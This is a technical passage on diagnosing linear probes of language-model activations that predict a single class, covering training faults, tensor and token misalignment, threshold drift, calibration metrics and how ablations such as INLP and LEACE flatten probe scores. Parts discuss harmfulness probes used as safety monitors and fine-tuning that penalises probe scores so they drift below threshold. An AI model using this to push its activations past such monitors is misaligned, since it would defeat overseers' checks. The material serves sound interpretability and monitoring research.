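If the optimiser stops early, the probe tends to end up close to a constant predictor. In *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans*, Rubruck, Bauer and colleagues (2024) showed that networks with bias terms first learn to output the average of the labels for every input, and only later learn to tell inputs apart. They proved this for linear networks trained on squared error, and observed the same early phase in convolutional networks.

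Their formula for a one-layer linear model gives the speed of learning along each input direction. If the data are suitably symmetric and the weights start at zero, training has covered a fraction 1 − e^(−dt) of the way by time t, where d is the mean square of the inputs along that direction. The bias acts like an extra input that always equals 1. Suppose the activations of all inputs share a mean vector with a squared length of 100, and the direction that separates the classes has a variance of 1. Then d is 101 for the constant part (100 from the mean and 1 from the bias) and 1 for the signal. At t = 0.05, the model has learned 99% of the constant part and 5% of the signal.

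Removing the bias does not solve the problem, because the shared mean can have the same effect. Rubruck and colleagues found that correlations in the inputs can cause the same early phase in networks without bias terms. Subtracting the mean from the activations should help more, since it reduces d for the constant part from 101 to 1 in this example.

The loss curve of such a run drops quickly to about L₀ and then flattens. A rule that ends training when the loss stops improving may trigger on this plateau. A simple test is to train ten times longer and see whether the loss falls further. Since logistic regression with a penalty on squared weights has only one minimum, runs from different starting points should also end at the same w. If they don't, at least one has not converged.

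Jiang allows up to 10,000 iterations, records how many each fit used, and marks a result as failed if the probe at any layer did not converge. The Gemini team trained its probes for 1,000 passes over the full training set and saw little or no overfitting on validation data. Training a linear probe for too long therefore seems much less risky than stopping too soon.

### Missing and infinite values

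A single invalid number in the training data can make a probe give every input the same label. The 16-bit format float16 cannot hold values above 65,504, so a very large activation becomes infinite. Subtracting infinity from infinity, for example during rescaling, gives NaN ("not a number"). Arithmetic with NaN gives NaN, so one such value can turn the gradient, then all the weights, and then every score into NaN. The comparison "NaN > 0" is false, so the probe labels every input negative without an error message.

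Counting the non-finite values in the activations, weights and scores takes one line of code each. Scikit-learn's logistic regression raises an error on such inputs, but hand-written training code often does not. Storing activations in 32-bit precision prevents most overflows. Replacing NaN with zero hides the fault, since an all-zero input gets a score equal to the bias, b.

### Labels attached to the wrong tokens

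A probe needs the activation of the right token for each label. Programs usually process several texts at once and pad the shorter ones with filler tokens to the same length. If the filler goes at the end and the code simply takes the last position, it reads filler for all but the longest texts. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, describe a setup with padding on the right and a probe on the last token, which works only if "last" means the last real token.

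The special token at the start of the input moves every other token one place to the right, so labels made without it are off by one. Code that reads position 0 gets the special token's activation for every input, so the probe's scores are usually constant.

Mismatches between whole examples and their labels are harder to spot. If the program shuffles the texts before recording the activations but keeps the labels in their old order, the labels are effectively random. The probe may then memorise the training set and fail on held-out data, or predict the base rate for every input if the regularisation penalty is strong.

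A researcher can catch most mismatches between activations and labels by printing the token at each recorded position next to its label for about twenty inputs. If the labels are for individual tokens, the researcher can also shift them all one place to the left or right and train again. If accuracy jumps, the original alignment was wrong. The researcher can also train a probe to predict something that the right activation must contain, such as which of two common words the current token is.

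### Reading the wrong tensor

The code can also read the right token from the wrong tensor in the network. Jiang found two examples of this in widely used models, and neither raises an error.

One fault occurs in Mamba, a type of language model that processes text with a running memory instead of attention. Each Mamba block returns its output and a "residual" separately. The full residual stream after the block is the sum of the two, although the name "residual" suggests that it is already the full stream. Jiang found that the difference between the residual and the full stream was 0.31 times as long as the full stream in the middle of the network, and over 0.90 times as long at either end.

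The other example concerns GPT-NeoX, the architecture of the open Pythia models. A standard software option returns the residual stream at every layer, but the last tensor has already passed through the network's final normalisation, which rescales each vector. Jiang had to leave out one comparison at the last layer of a Pythia model because the probe read the normalised tensor while the ablation changed the unnormalised one.

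A change in the scale of the activations after training can be enough to make a probe predict one class for every input. Suppose a probe has a bias of −3, and w·h is about 0 for harmless requests and about 6 for harmful ones. If the code later reads a tensor whose values are ten times smaller, w·h ranges from about 0 to 0.6, and the scores range from about −3 to −2.4. The probe then classifies every request as harmless, even though harmful requests still score higher than harmless ones.

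Jiang avoids the problem by using the same code to read and change activations, always at the same point after a block. Researchers can test their own code by writing a known vector into the residual stream and reading it back with the function that supplies the probe's inputs. The two vectors should match up to rounding error.

### Constant solutions in training without labels

Some probes are trained without labels, and then the training objective itself may allow a constant answer. The best-known method of this kind is contrast-consistent search (CCS), which Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. It turns each yes-no question into two texts, one ending in "Yes" and one in "No". A linear probe assigns them probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ of being true. Since exactly one of the texts is true, the two should add up to 1,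 and the consistency loss penalises any deviation:

consistency loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]²

A probe that outputs 0.5 for every text has a consistency loss of exactly zero and has learned nothing. Burns and colleagues therefore add a confidence loss, which is small only if at least one of the two probabilities is close to 0:

confidence loss = min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The confidence loss alone would not work either, because a probe could minimize it by outputting 0 for every text. With both terms, a probe that outputs a constant k has a total loss of (2k − 1)² + k². As Farquhar and colleagues note, this is lowest at k = 0.4. The loss there is 0.2, whereas a perfectly consistent and confident probe has a loss of 0. The value 0.2 therefore serves the same purpose as L₀ in training with labels, and a CCS probe with a loss near 0.2 is probably constant.

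The fault is less clear from the predicted labels. CCS predicts "Yes" if the average of p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ exceeds 0.5. For a constant probe, this average is exactly 0.5, so every prediction is "No".

A different constant answer makes both terms of the loss 0. If p⁺ is 0 and p⁻ is 1 for every question, the probe answers "No" every time, having only learned to tell the two endings apart. Burns and colleagues prevent this by subtracting the mean activation of the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and likewise for the "No" texts. A linear probe's average score is then its bias, b, in both groups, so it can't give one group only negative scores and the other only positive ones. If someone omits this step, or uses means from another dataset, the probe can again answer "No" to everything with a very low loss.

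A low loss doesn't show that the probe has found truth, either. Farquhar and colleagues proved that for any way of dividing the questions into two groups, some probe achieves the optimal loss by predicting the groups, though that probe may not be linear. In one experiment, they added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of film reviews. CCS's accuracy at predicting whether a review was positive dropped to about 50%, and many of the probes had learned to detect the added word instead.

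CCS training also varies from run to run. Burns and colleagues ran it ten times and kept the probe with the lowest loss, and EleutherAI, a research organisation, warns that it may take many trials. In *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026) applied CCS to pairs of harmful and safe statements, and they note that an under-trained probe may output values near 0.5 for every input. One of their measures, Polar Consistency, is zero for such a probe but only 0.001 in their example of a probe that separates the statements well. They therefore add a Contradiction Index. To calculate it, they multiply the probe's outputs for the two statements when both end in "Yes", do the same for "No", and add the products. The index is 0.17 for the good probe and 0.5 for a probe that always outputs 0.5.

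### Testing the pipeline on a signal that is certainly there

Each of these checks tests for a particular fault. A broader test is to run the same code on data where it ought to succeed, preferably the activations from before the intervention. If the refitting code can't reach the old probe's accuracy there, its failure on the ablated activations is not evidence about the ablation. Both runs should use the same number of examples, base rate and penalty.

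Success before the ablation doesn't prove that the code can handle the ablated activations, which may have a different scale or contain new missing values. For that, the researcher can plant a signal in them. One way is to give the inputs random labels, pick a random direction, and add a vector along it to the activations of every input labelled positive. If the length of this vector is 4 times the standard deviation of the activations along that direction, the planted signal alone allows an AUROC of 0.998. The random labels make sure that no real property of the inputs can help the probe. (Probes trained on random labels with nothing planted serve a separate purpose, as a control.)

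A real probe will fall somewhat short of 0.998 if it has few examples and many weights. Repeating the test with shorter vectors shows how weak a signal the pipeline can detect. If the pipeline detects a planted separation of 4 but not a separation of 1, and it fails to find the real property, the property may still be present at the weaker level.

Adding a vector to stored activations skips the steps that produced them, so it can't reveal that they came from the wrong token position or tensor. The researcher can test those steps by planting the signal in the text, for example by ending every positive prompt with "Banana" and every negative one with "Shed". Farquhar and colleagues found this difference prominent enough in the activations for simple clustering to detect it without labels. A probe trained with labels on the last token should therefore separate the two groups almost perfectly.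 If it also fails before the ablation, the ablation isn't the cause, and the fault is somewhere between the text and the probe.

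## When the scores have moved past the threshold

An intervention can push every score over the threshold and still leave the two classes as far apart as before, as in case A. A researcher can then restore the probe's accuracy by refitting only the bias on new labelled data.

### How an intervention moves every score

Suppose a researcher steers a network by adding the same vector v to every activation at the layer where the probe reads. The new score of an input is

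s′ = w·(h + v) + b = s + w·v

The shift w·v doesn't depend on h, so all scores move by the same amount. Their order and AUROC stay the same, and an input's predicted label changes only if the shift moves its score across the threshold.

The shift along the probe's direction w is the length of v times the cosine of the angle between v and w. In a space with 4,096 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 1/64 with w, so a random vector of length 8 shifts the activations by about 0.125 along w. A vector of the same length at 60° to w shifts them by 4. If each class has a standard deviation of 1 along w, the random vector changes hardly any labels, while the other vector can easily make the probe predict one class for every input.

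A change of scale also moves the scores. If an intervention multiplies every activation by a positive number k, the score becomes k(w·h) + b. The bias doesn't scale with the rest, so the boundary moves from w·h = −b to w·h = −b/k. The order of the scores is again unchanged. An intervention that both rescales and shifts gives

s′ = k·s + (1 − k)·b + w·v

This is a straight-line function of the old score, so two fitted numbers are enough to undo it.

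The formulas are exact only if v and k are the same for every input. If the researcher steers at an earlier layer, the layers in between process the added vector differently for each input, so the shifts vary. If the shifts are larger on average for one class than for the other, the distance between the class means changes, and so does AUROC.

Real model updates often come close to shifting and rescaling a probe's scores. Shire and Kim modelled the false-positive rate after an update using only the mean and standard deviation of the benign prompts' new scores. Their approximation matched the change in the rate to within a factor of 1.5 in 57 of 63 preregistered comparisons, and in 17 of the 22 where the rate had moved. In their tests, a warning check based on AUROC flagged 1.9% of the cases in which the false-positive rate had at least doubled or halved. A check that estimated the new rate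 from the scores of stored benign prompts flagged 91.8% of them, and raised false alarms in about a tenth of the other cases.

The downward drift of both classes' scores was more extreme in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, because the fine-tuning penalised high probe scores. A plot of the activations over the first five steps shows both classes moving together along −w while remaining separate.

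Probes trained from scratch on the fine-tuned models had an AUROC of 0.88 for Mistral 7B and 0.90 for a version of Llama 3 8B, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 before fine-tuning. These figures come from the best layer in each model, whereas the frozen probe read layer 19. They show that harmfulness was still linearly decodable somewhere in the network, but not how well the frozen probe would have done with a new threshold. The plot suggests that it would have recovered much of its accuracy.

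### Refitting the threshold on labelled data

To refit the threshold, the researcher records activations for labelled inputs after the intervention and splits them into a calibration set and a test set. Variants of the same text should go in the same set. The researcher then fits only b on the calibration set, leaving the weights w and the rescaling of the activations unchanged. Under log loss, the best b makes the average predicted probability equal to the share of positives in the calibration set. Another option is to choose the threshold with the highest balanced accuracy. Finally, the researcher measures accuracy on the test set.

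In case A, the refit lowers the bias by 5, which corrects the predicted labels but not the probabilities. By Bayes' rule, the log odds that an input with original score s is positive are 4(s − 5). The refitted probe gives log odds of s − 5, so it is underconfident.

Platt scaling corrects this by fitting a slope a as well as a constant c:

p = 1/(1 + e^(−(a·s + c)))

With enough data from case A, fitting gives a slope of a = 4 and a bias of c = −20. The log loss falls from 0.18 to 0.06, but the labels don't change, because both versions switch from negative to positive at s = 5. The bias usually matters much more than the slope for diagnosing a one-class output.

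A positive Platt slope leaves AUROC unchanged, and a clearly negative one means the probe now ranks the classes in reverse. If the slope is close to 0, Platt scaling has itself produced a constant predictor, which can happen by accident on small samples. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026), a study of language models that grade other models' answers, reports that 20.3% of its Platt fits collapsed to a slope below 0.01. It attributes this to small samples in which the grader was almost always right or almost always wrong. A researcher who sees a slope near 0 should therefore check the AUROC of the raw scores before concluding that the signal is gone.

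Fitting the bias alone takes very little data. Suppose the researcher estimates the two class means from n examples each and places the threshold midway between them. The standard error of this midpoint is σ/√(2n), where σ is the standard deviation of the scores within each class. With four examples of each class and means 4σ apart, the expected balanced accuracy is 97.0%, compared with 97.7% for the ideal threshold. With means 1σ apart, it is 68.1%, compared with 69.1%.

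AUROC predicts what a new threshold can achieve. For normal scores with equal spread, the best balanced accuracy is

Φ(d/2) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(AUROC)/√2)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. This ceiling is 57% for an AUROC of 0.6, 72% for 0.8 and 93% for 0.98. If a threshold refit ends up far below it, the calibration set probably differs from the test set, or the scores are far from normal.

### Where the calibration data should come from

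A threshold fitted on one kind of input can fail on another even when the probe's direction works for both. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) fitted a compliance probe separately in each of 20 domains and applied each probe to the other domains. AUROC fell only from 0.952 within a domain to 0.943 across domains. A threshold set for a 5% false-positive rate in one domain gave a median rate of 7% in the others, but at least 26% in the worst 5% of domain pairs.

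For a diagnosis, the calibration and test inputs should come from the same distribution, because otherwise a mismatch between them looks like lost signal. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* deliberately chooses thresholds on validation data from a different distribution than the test data. That is sensible for a monitor that will face unfamiliar prompts, but it measures how well the whole system will perform in use rather than whether the probe has lost signal.

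Running the same threshold refit on activations from before the intervention also helps, because even a working probe can gain a few points from a new threshold without any intervention.

### Recalibrating without labels

If there are no labels, the researcher can use median centring, which subtracts the median of the new scores from every score. The probe then labels half of the inputs positive, which works well if half of them really are positive. If the true base rate π is known and differs from 50%, the researcher should instead set the threshold so that a share π of the scores is above it.

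A wrong assumption about the base rate can make the probe much less accurate. Suppose only 10% of the inputs are positive and the classes are 4 standard deviations apart. The median score then lies inside the negative class, so a probe with its threshold at the median labels 44% of the negative inputs positive. Its accuracy is about 60%, although a well-placed threshold would give more than 97%.

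Median centring also removes a one-class output when the scores carry no signal. In case B, where both classes have the same scores, it splits the labels evenly and is right half of the time. So a researcher still needs some labelled inputs to check whether the repair worked. Shire and Kim cite a proof, from work on probes for vision-language models, that no correction computed from unlabelled scores alone can be calibrated for every possible update.

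Safety researchers often have plenty of prompts they know are benign, but few fresh harmful ones. They can set the threshold at, say, the 99th percentile of the benign scores, so the probe flags 1% of benign prompts. When Shire and Kim did this with stored or fresh benign prompts, the average false-positive rate returned to between 0.96 and 1.02 times its target.

This method controls the false alarm rate but doesn't guarantee that the probe will detect harmful prompts. In case B, a threshold at the 95th percentile of the benign scores would flag 5% of benign prompts and 5% of harmful ones. The method can also lower accuracy when the classes overlap. At a separation of 1, the same threshold catches only 26% of harmful prompts, and balanced accuracy is 60%, compared with 69% for a threshold midway between the classes.

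Both effects may explain the mixed results in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*. In one fine-tuned model, resetting the threshold on 100 benign prompts raised mean balanced accuracy from 0.602 to 0.713 on 200 new prompts of each class. In a broader comparison with Llama, the same kind of reset raised accuracy in eight of twelve combinations of layer and random seed but lowered it in the other four.

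### Why a low calibration error can hide a constant probe

A probe is calibrated if its probabilities match the observed frequencies, so that about 70% of the inputs with p = 0.7 are positive. A reliability diagram groups the inputs into bins by p and plots the share of positives in each bin against the bin's average p. If the probe is calibrated, the points lie on the diagonal.

The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average distance from the diagonal, weighted by the number of inputs in each bin:

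ECE = Σ (n_k/N) · |ȳ_k − p̄_k|

Here n_k is the number of inputs in bin k, ȳ_k is the share of them that are positive, and p̄_k is their average predicted probability.

A probe that outputs the base rate for every input is perfectly calibrated. All its inputs fall into one bin, where the share of positives equals the prediction, so the reliability diagram has a single point on the diagonal and the ECE is 0. So a low ECE alone can't rule out a probe that predicts one class for every input.

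The Brier score is the mean of (p − y)², where y is 1 for a positive example and 0 for a negative one. It splits into three terms:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

- Reliability, Σ (n_k/N)(p̄_k − ȳ_k)², is the squared calibration error. Despite the name, lower is better.
- Resolution, Σ (n_k/N)(ȳ_k − ȳ)², measures how much the share of positives differs between bins, where ȳ is the share in the whole test set.
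- Uncertainty, ȳ(1 − ȳ), depends only on the test set and is 0.25 when the classes are equal.

The split is exact if all predictions within a bin are the same. A constant predictor puts every input in one bin, which has the same share of positives as the whole test set, so the predictor's resolution is 0 whatever probability it outputs. A perfect probe's resolution equals the uncertainty.

The table applies this to cases A and B with equal classes, using very narrow bins.

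| Probe | ECE | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case A, frozen | 0.46 | 0.42 | 0.23 | 0.44 |
| Case A, new bias | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.23 | 0.04 |
| Case A, Platt scaling | 0 | 0 | 0.23 | 0.02 |
| Case B, frozen | 0.49 | 0.24 | 0 | 0.49 |
| Case B, Platt scaling | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The useful probe and the useless one have similar ECEs before recalibration, and both have an ECE of 0 after Platt scaling. Only resolution distinguishes them before and after scaling. Resolution, like a histogram, can also reveal a two-sided signal that AUROC misses.

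The measured resolution depends a lot on the choice of bins. In case A, the frozen probe gives 89% of the inputs a probability above 0.9. With ten bins of equal width, most inputs from both classes therefore fall in the top bin, and the measured resolution is only 0.03. Ten bins with equal numbers of inputs, sorted by the raw score s, give the correct value of 0.23. Even when there is no signal, chance produces a small positive resolution, which averages about 0.01 with ten bins and 200 balanced test inputs.

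### A model that always answers YES

Like a probe, a language model can predict one class for every input. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked the small open model Qwen3-0.6B whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from a list of premises. Half of the conclusions were valid, and the other half differed from a valid one by a single edit that changed the meaning. The model answered YES every time, so its accuracy was exactly 50%.

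The last step of a language model computes a number, called a logit, for each possible next token. The margin is the YES logit minus the NO logit. If only these two answers are allowed, the model answers YES when the margin is above 0. Each logit is a linear function of the final activation vector, so the margin is too. The model's answer is therefore the output of a linear classifier with a threshold of 0 and weights learned during the model's own training.

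All 1,200 margins were positive, with a mean 4.6 standard deviations above the threshold. But valid conclusions tended to have higher margins, and AUROC was 0.887. The conclusions came from 30 logical structures. Villuri and colleagues fitted one new threshold on 29 of these structures and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each structure. Accuracy rose from 50% to 81.0%, close to the ceiling of 80.4% that the formula for normal scores gives for this AUROC.

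Platt scaling did no better than the single threshold. Median centring also reached 81.0%, because exactly half of the conclusions were valid. A method that estimates the offset from placeholder text instead of real questions reached only 55.9%. When a threshold fitted on one phrasing of the question was applied to another, accuracy was 77% to 83% if the two phrasings had similar offsets, and 63% to 75% if the offsets differed by 2 standard deviations.

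Adding four worked examples to the prompt had much the same effect as a new threshold. The offset fell from 4.64 to 0.01 standard deviations and accuracy rose to 81.9%, while AUROC rose only slightly, from 0.880 to 0.893. Changing the prompt can thus move the scores by several standard deviations, so researchers comparing a model before and after an intervention should keep the prompt format fixed.

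### Miscalibrated, misaligned or absent

Villuri and colleagues compare the AUROC of the margin with that of a trained probe to distinguish three regimes in which a model's answers can be uninformative. The AUROC of a frozen probe can be compared with that of a refitted one in the same way.

| Regime | Model's answer | Frozen probe after an intervention | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibrated | The margin has a high AUROC, but the threshold is misplaced | The frozen probe has a high AUROC, but the threshold is misplaced | A new threshold |
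| Misaligned | The margin's AUROC is near 0.5, and a trained probe's is high | The frozen probe's AUROC is near 0.5, and a refitted probe's is high | New weights |
| Absent | Both AUROCs are low | Both AUROCs are low | None that a linear probe can supply |

Real cases can fall between these regimes. On the logic task, a probe trained on Qwen3-0.6B's activations had an AUROC of 0.964, compared with 0.887 for the margin. The misplaced threshold caused most of the failure, but the margin's direction was also somewhat worse than the probe's.

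The same model also answered YES to every question on a second task, which asked where an ant ends up after a series of moves on a grid. For paths of four to six moves, the AUROC was 0.538 for the margin and 0.581 for the probe, so there was almost no signal to recover. For paths of two or three moves, the AUROC was 0.587 for the margin and 0.704 for the probe, and a new threshold on the margin would probably give only about 56% accuracy. The model gave the same answers in all three settings, but the causes were different.

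The same arithmetic applies to a model's answer and a probe's prediction, since both come from comparing a linear score with a threshold. But a misplaced threshold means something different in each case. It makes the model's answers wrong if the threshold is the model's own, whereas in a frozen probe it makes only the probe's predictions wrong, and the model may behave exactly as it did before.

Villuri and colleagues use "absent" when a trained probe finds no additional signal at any layer. Comparing a frozen probe with a refitted one gives weaker evidence of absence, because the comparison usually covers one layer and the property may still be readable at another. The refitted probe may also have failed in training.

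One of their results doesn't fit any of the three regimes. When the answer options were arbitrary letters instead of words, the larger Qwen3-4B had a margin AUROC of 0.03 for one order of the options. The ranking was reversed, so moving the threshold left accuracy at about 50%. Platt scaling with a negative slope would presumably have corrected the ranking by reversing the order of the scores.

### Do thresholds or rankings fail to transfer?

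Mishra and colleagues claim that changing the writing style preserves the ranking. Their accuracy figures allow a direct test of this claim, because they list accuracy for each model and style at both a fixed cutoff of 0.5 and the best cutoff for that style.

At the fixed cutoff, the average accuracy of the four models was 70.3% on textbook prose and 60.8% on the other three styles, a loss of 9.4 points. At the best cutoffs, it was 73.3% and 65.7%, a loss of 7.6 points. New cutoffs therefore removed only about 2 of the 9 points. Most of the loss came from worse ranking, consistent with the average fall in AUROC of 0.095. The new cutoffs raised accuracy on the other three styles by almost 5 points, but this overstates their effect on the loss because they also raised accuracy by 3 points on textbook prose, where the style had not changed.

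This seems to conflict with how widely the best cutoffs varied between styles. The likely reason is that many of the probes' probabilities were very close to 0 or 1, so a cutoff can move far along the probability scale without changing the predictions for many statements. Comparing thresholds on the raw score s, in units of the within-class standard deviation, avoids this problem.

Averaged over all models and styles, the ECE was 0.341 for the raw probabilities and 0.135 after Platt scaling. Only one of the 16 combinations was below 0.05, the level that Mishra and colleagues treat as well calibrated. But they computed these values on about 100 statements with ten bins, and with so few statements even a perfectly calibrated probe would have an ECE of roughly 0.1 by chance. Platt scaling may therefore have worked better than 0.135 suggests.

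### What a new threshold cannot repair

Changing the threshold can't fix a probe whose scores no longer rank positive examples above negative ones. When Mishra and colleagues applied their frozen probes to questions from a different medical exam, AUROC was between 0.52 and 0.60. If the scores in each class are normally distributed with equal variance, an AUROC of 0.60 limits balanced accuracy to about 57% at any threshold.

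When a probe predicts one class because its scores have moved far past the threshold, it may also have become worse at ranking the inputs. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) tests five probes for harmful prompts that had an AUROC of 0.996 to 0.999 on ordinary test data. On 70 matched pairs of harmful and harmless prompts, the frozen probes flagged between 48 and 69 of the 70 harmless prompts as harmful. Choosing a new threshold on other matched pairs reduced the error, but it was still between 22.9% and 32.9% because AUROC on these pairs was only 0.701 to 0.860.

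The probes did better within pairs, scoring the harmful prompt higher than its harmless twin in 83% to 93% of them. The scores therefore probably also depend on something the two prompts share, such as their topic, so no single threshold suits every topic. A separate threshold for each topic might work if there are enough labelled prompts to fit them and the probe's user can tell which topic a new prompt belongs to. If accuracy is still low, the next step is to refit the weights.

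## What each kind of ablation does to a probe's score

Some ablations force a frozen probe to give every input the same score, regardless of what the network has lost. A researcher could then derive the one-class output algebraically, without running the network. Other ablations don't determine the probe's predictions in advance, but they shift its scores as a side effect.

### Ablating the probe's own direction

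Directional ablation removes from each activation its component along one direction. If u is a vector of length 1 in that direction, the ablated activation is

h′ = h − (h·u)u

A researcher who wants to delete what a probe detects will naturally choose the probe's own direction, u = w/|w|, where |w| is the length of w. Then h·u = (w·h)/|w| and w·u = |w|, so the new score is

s′ = w·h − (h·u)(w·u) + b = w·h − w·h + b = b

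The formula no longer contains the input, so every input scores b, as in case C. This would be true even if the activations still encoded the property along many other directions. Testing a frozen probe after removing its own direction from the activations is therefore circular.

In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) choose a projection that makes a trained classifier useless on the data, then train a new classifier to see what class information is left.

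The circular test is still a good check on the code. If the scores vary by more than rounding error, the ablation and the probe may be acting on different tensors, or the formula may be wrong. It is easy to forget to divide w by its length, in which case the ablation multiplies w·h by 1 − |w|². If |w| = 2, the factor is −3 and the probe ranks the inputs in reverse. If |w| = 0.5, the factor is 0.75 and the ablation seems to have barely worked.

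If the researcher ablates a direction v other than that of the probe's weight vector w, the frozen probe's scores can still vary with the input. They now depend on the part of w perpendicular to v, which has 44% of w's length even when the cosine between w and v is 0.9.

### Setting the component to its mean

Directional ablation sets the component along u to 0, although its average over real inputs may be far from 0. A gentler version sets it to that average. With μ for the mean activation,

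h′ = h − ((h − μ)·u)u

Mean ablation of the probe's own direction changes every score to w·μ + b, which is the probe's average score before the ablation. Plain directional ablation changes every score to b, which can have the opposite sign. Suppose the average score was +0.5 and b is −12. (Large biases are common because the activations are often centred far from the origin and b has to cancel w·μ.) Plain directional ablation then makes the probe label every input negative, while mean ablation makes it label every input positive, even though both remove exactly the same information.

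If the classes are equally common and equally spread, the average score, w·μ + b, lies close to the threshold of 0. It may be so close that rounding determines the labels. The 16-bit format bfloat16 rounds an entry between 1 and 2 by up to 0.004, which adds noise of about 0.002 to the score of a probe with |w| = 1. With an average score of 0.0005, the labels would therefore be a mixture that looks like guessing, while an average score of 0.02 would give every input the same label.

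The inputs used to compute μ also affect the probe's score. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) points out that mean ablation deletes only information that varies across the reference inputs and keeps what they share. If a researcher computes μ from harmful requests alone, the edit gives every request the average harmful score, and the probe labels them all harmful.

### Replacing a component's output

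Researchers also ablate components of the network, such as an attention head or an MLP. Let a be the component's output for an input, and let r be everything else in the residual stream, so the full stream is h = r + a. If the probe is applied before any later component adds its output, the ablation affects the score only through what replaces a.

- Zero ablation replaces a with zeros, so s′ = s − w·a.
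- Mean ablation replaces a with its average ā over a reference set, so s′ = s − w·(a − ā).
- Resampling replaces a with the component's output for another input x′, so s′ = s − w·a + w·a(x′).

Zero ablation can cause a one-class output even if the component is unrelated to the property. If the component adds 5 to every score, removing it lowers the class means from +2 and −2 to −3 and −7, and the probe labels almost every input negative, which is case A in the other direction. Mean ablation of the same component would leave every score unchanged.

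If the component carried the whole difference between the classes, mean ablation gives both classes the same average score, and only r still varies. When r contributes little variation, the scores cluster around the old average, and the probe may predict one class for every input. Replacing all of h gives every input the same score, b under zero ablation and w·μ + b under mean ablation, as for a single direction.

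Resampling behaves differently because it keeps the variation across inputs. If the researcher replaces all of h with the activation of a random input from the same test set, each input gets some other input's score. The probe still predicts positive about as often as before, but its predictions no longer depend on the inputs they are assigned to. If the probe predicts one class for every input after this kind of resampling, that suggests a fault somewhere else.

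Resampling activations from a single class produces a one-class output by construction. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, recommend replacing activations with those from a closely matched prompt, for example running "The Colosseum is in" with activations from "The Louvre is in". If a researcher follows this advice by running harmful requests with activations from closely matched harmless ones, a working probe will classify every patched request as harmless, because it is correctly reading the activations the researcher inserted.

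*The Hydra Effect* (2023) notes that mean ablation inserts the average activation, whereas resampling averages the effects of many different replacements. The two agree for a linear score at the edited site, because averaging the scores of many resampled activations gives the score of the average activation. They can differ for the predicted labels and for anything later layers compute, because neither is a linear function of the activation.

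### Iterative nullspace projection

Iterative nullspace projection (INLP), the method of Ravfogel and colleagues, removes the directions that carry a property one after another:

1. Train a linear probe on the activations and take its direction u₁.
2. Subtract the component along u₁ from every activation.
3. Train a new probe on the result, take its direction u₂, and subtract that component too.
4. Repeat until no new probe predicts the property better than always guessing the most common class.

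Each new probe trains on activations that have no component along the earlier directions, so all the directions are perpendicular to one another. After k rounds the activation is

h′ = h − (h·u₁)u₁ − (h·u₂)u₂ − … − (h·uₖ)uₖ

After INLP, the first probe scores its bias b₁ for every input, the second scores b₂, and so on. Rerunning these frozen probes gives no new information. The evidence that INLP worked comes from the last probe, which was trained on the edited activations and still failed.

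A probe with several classes has one direction per class, so INLP can remove a large part of the activation. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) applied INLP to the final layer of BERT, a language model whose activations have 768 entries. Erasing information about where phrases end required removing 22 directions, erasing 12 parts of speech required 264, and erasing 41 types of grammatical dependency required 738. Removing those 738 directions cut the accuracy of BERT's word predictions from 94% to 7%, but removing 738 random directions cut it to 12%.

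When there are few classes, the edit can be too small to affect the model. In *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions*, Rozanova, Valentino and colleagues (2023) studied models that judge whether one sentence follows from another, and used INLP to erase that judgement from the vector that the final classifier takes as input. In one version of RoBERTa, the probe's accuracy fell from 78% to about 41%, while the model's own accuracy fell only from 79.8% to 78.2%. Another version's own accuracy fell by 16.5 points. Rozanova and colleagues attribute the weak effects to INLP removing only a few of the vector's many dimensions. RoBERTa's classifier also has a hidden layer, so it may use information in a form that linear probes miss.

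Many of INLP's rounds may be unnecessary. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) compared 35 rounds of INLP with a single projection along the difference between the class means, in experiments on gender in word embeddings. The single projection was about as effective at keeping linear probes from predicting gender, and it changed the embeddings less. Replacing all but the first eight INLP rounds with random projections gave similar results.

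### LEACE

A single projection suffices because no linear probe can beat a constant predictor once all the class means are equal, as *LEACE* (2023) proves. The method of that name, least-squares concept erasure, equalises the means with the smallest possible change to the activations. It works in four steps:

1. Subtract the mean activation μ.
2. Whiten the result, which means applying a linear map W that gives it variance 1 in every direction and no correlations.
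3. Keep only the part that lies along directions correlated with the labels, using an orthogonal projection P.
4. Undo the whitening with W⁺, the (pseudo)inverse of W, and subtract the result from the original activation.

In one line, this is

h′ = h − W⁺PW(h − μ)

With two classes the formula becomes simpler. Let δ be the difference between the class means, and let w be the weights of a probe fitted by least squares, which point along Σ⁻¹δ, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. Then

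h′ = h − [w·(h − μ)/(w·δ)] δ

LEACE measures each activation along the probe's direction w but subtracts along δ, the direction in which the classes differ. The edited activation h′ satisfies w·h′ = w·μ, where μ is the mean activation, so the frozen least-squares probe scores w·μ + b for every input. If the classes are roughly normal with equal covariances, logistic regression finds nearly the same direction, so its scores become nearly constant too. LEACE is a much better erasure method than directional ablation, but both make the frozen probe equally uninformative.

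*LEACE* gives a small example of why the LEACE edit changes activations less than an ordinary projection does. The first entry x₁ and the class z are each +1 or −1 at random, and the second entry is x₂ = x₁ + z. A probe that scores x₂ − x₁ recovers the class perfectly, although the class means differ only in x₂. The table shows the two edits that the paper compares and adds ablation of the probe's own direction.

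| Edit | Edited activation | Frozen probe's score | Class means afterwards | Mean squared change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ablate the probe's direction | Both entries become (x₁ + x₂)/2 | 0 for every input | (½, ½) and (−½, −½) | 0.5 |
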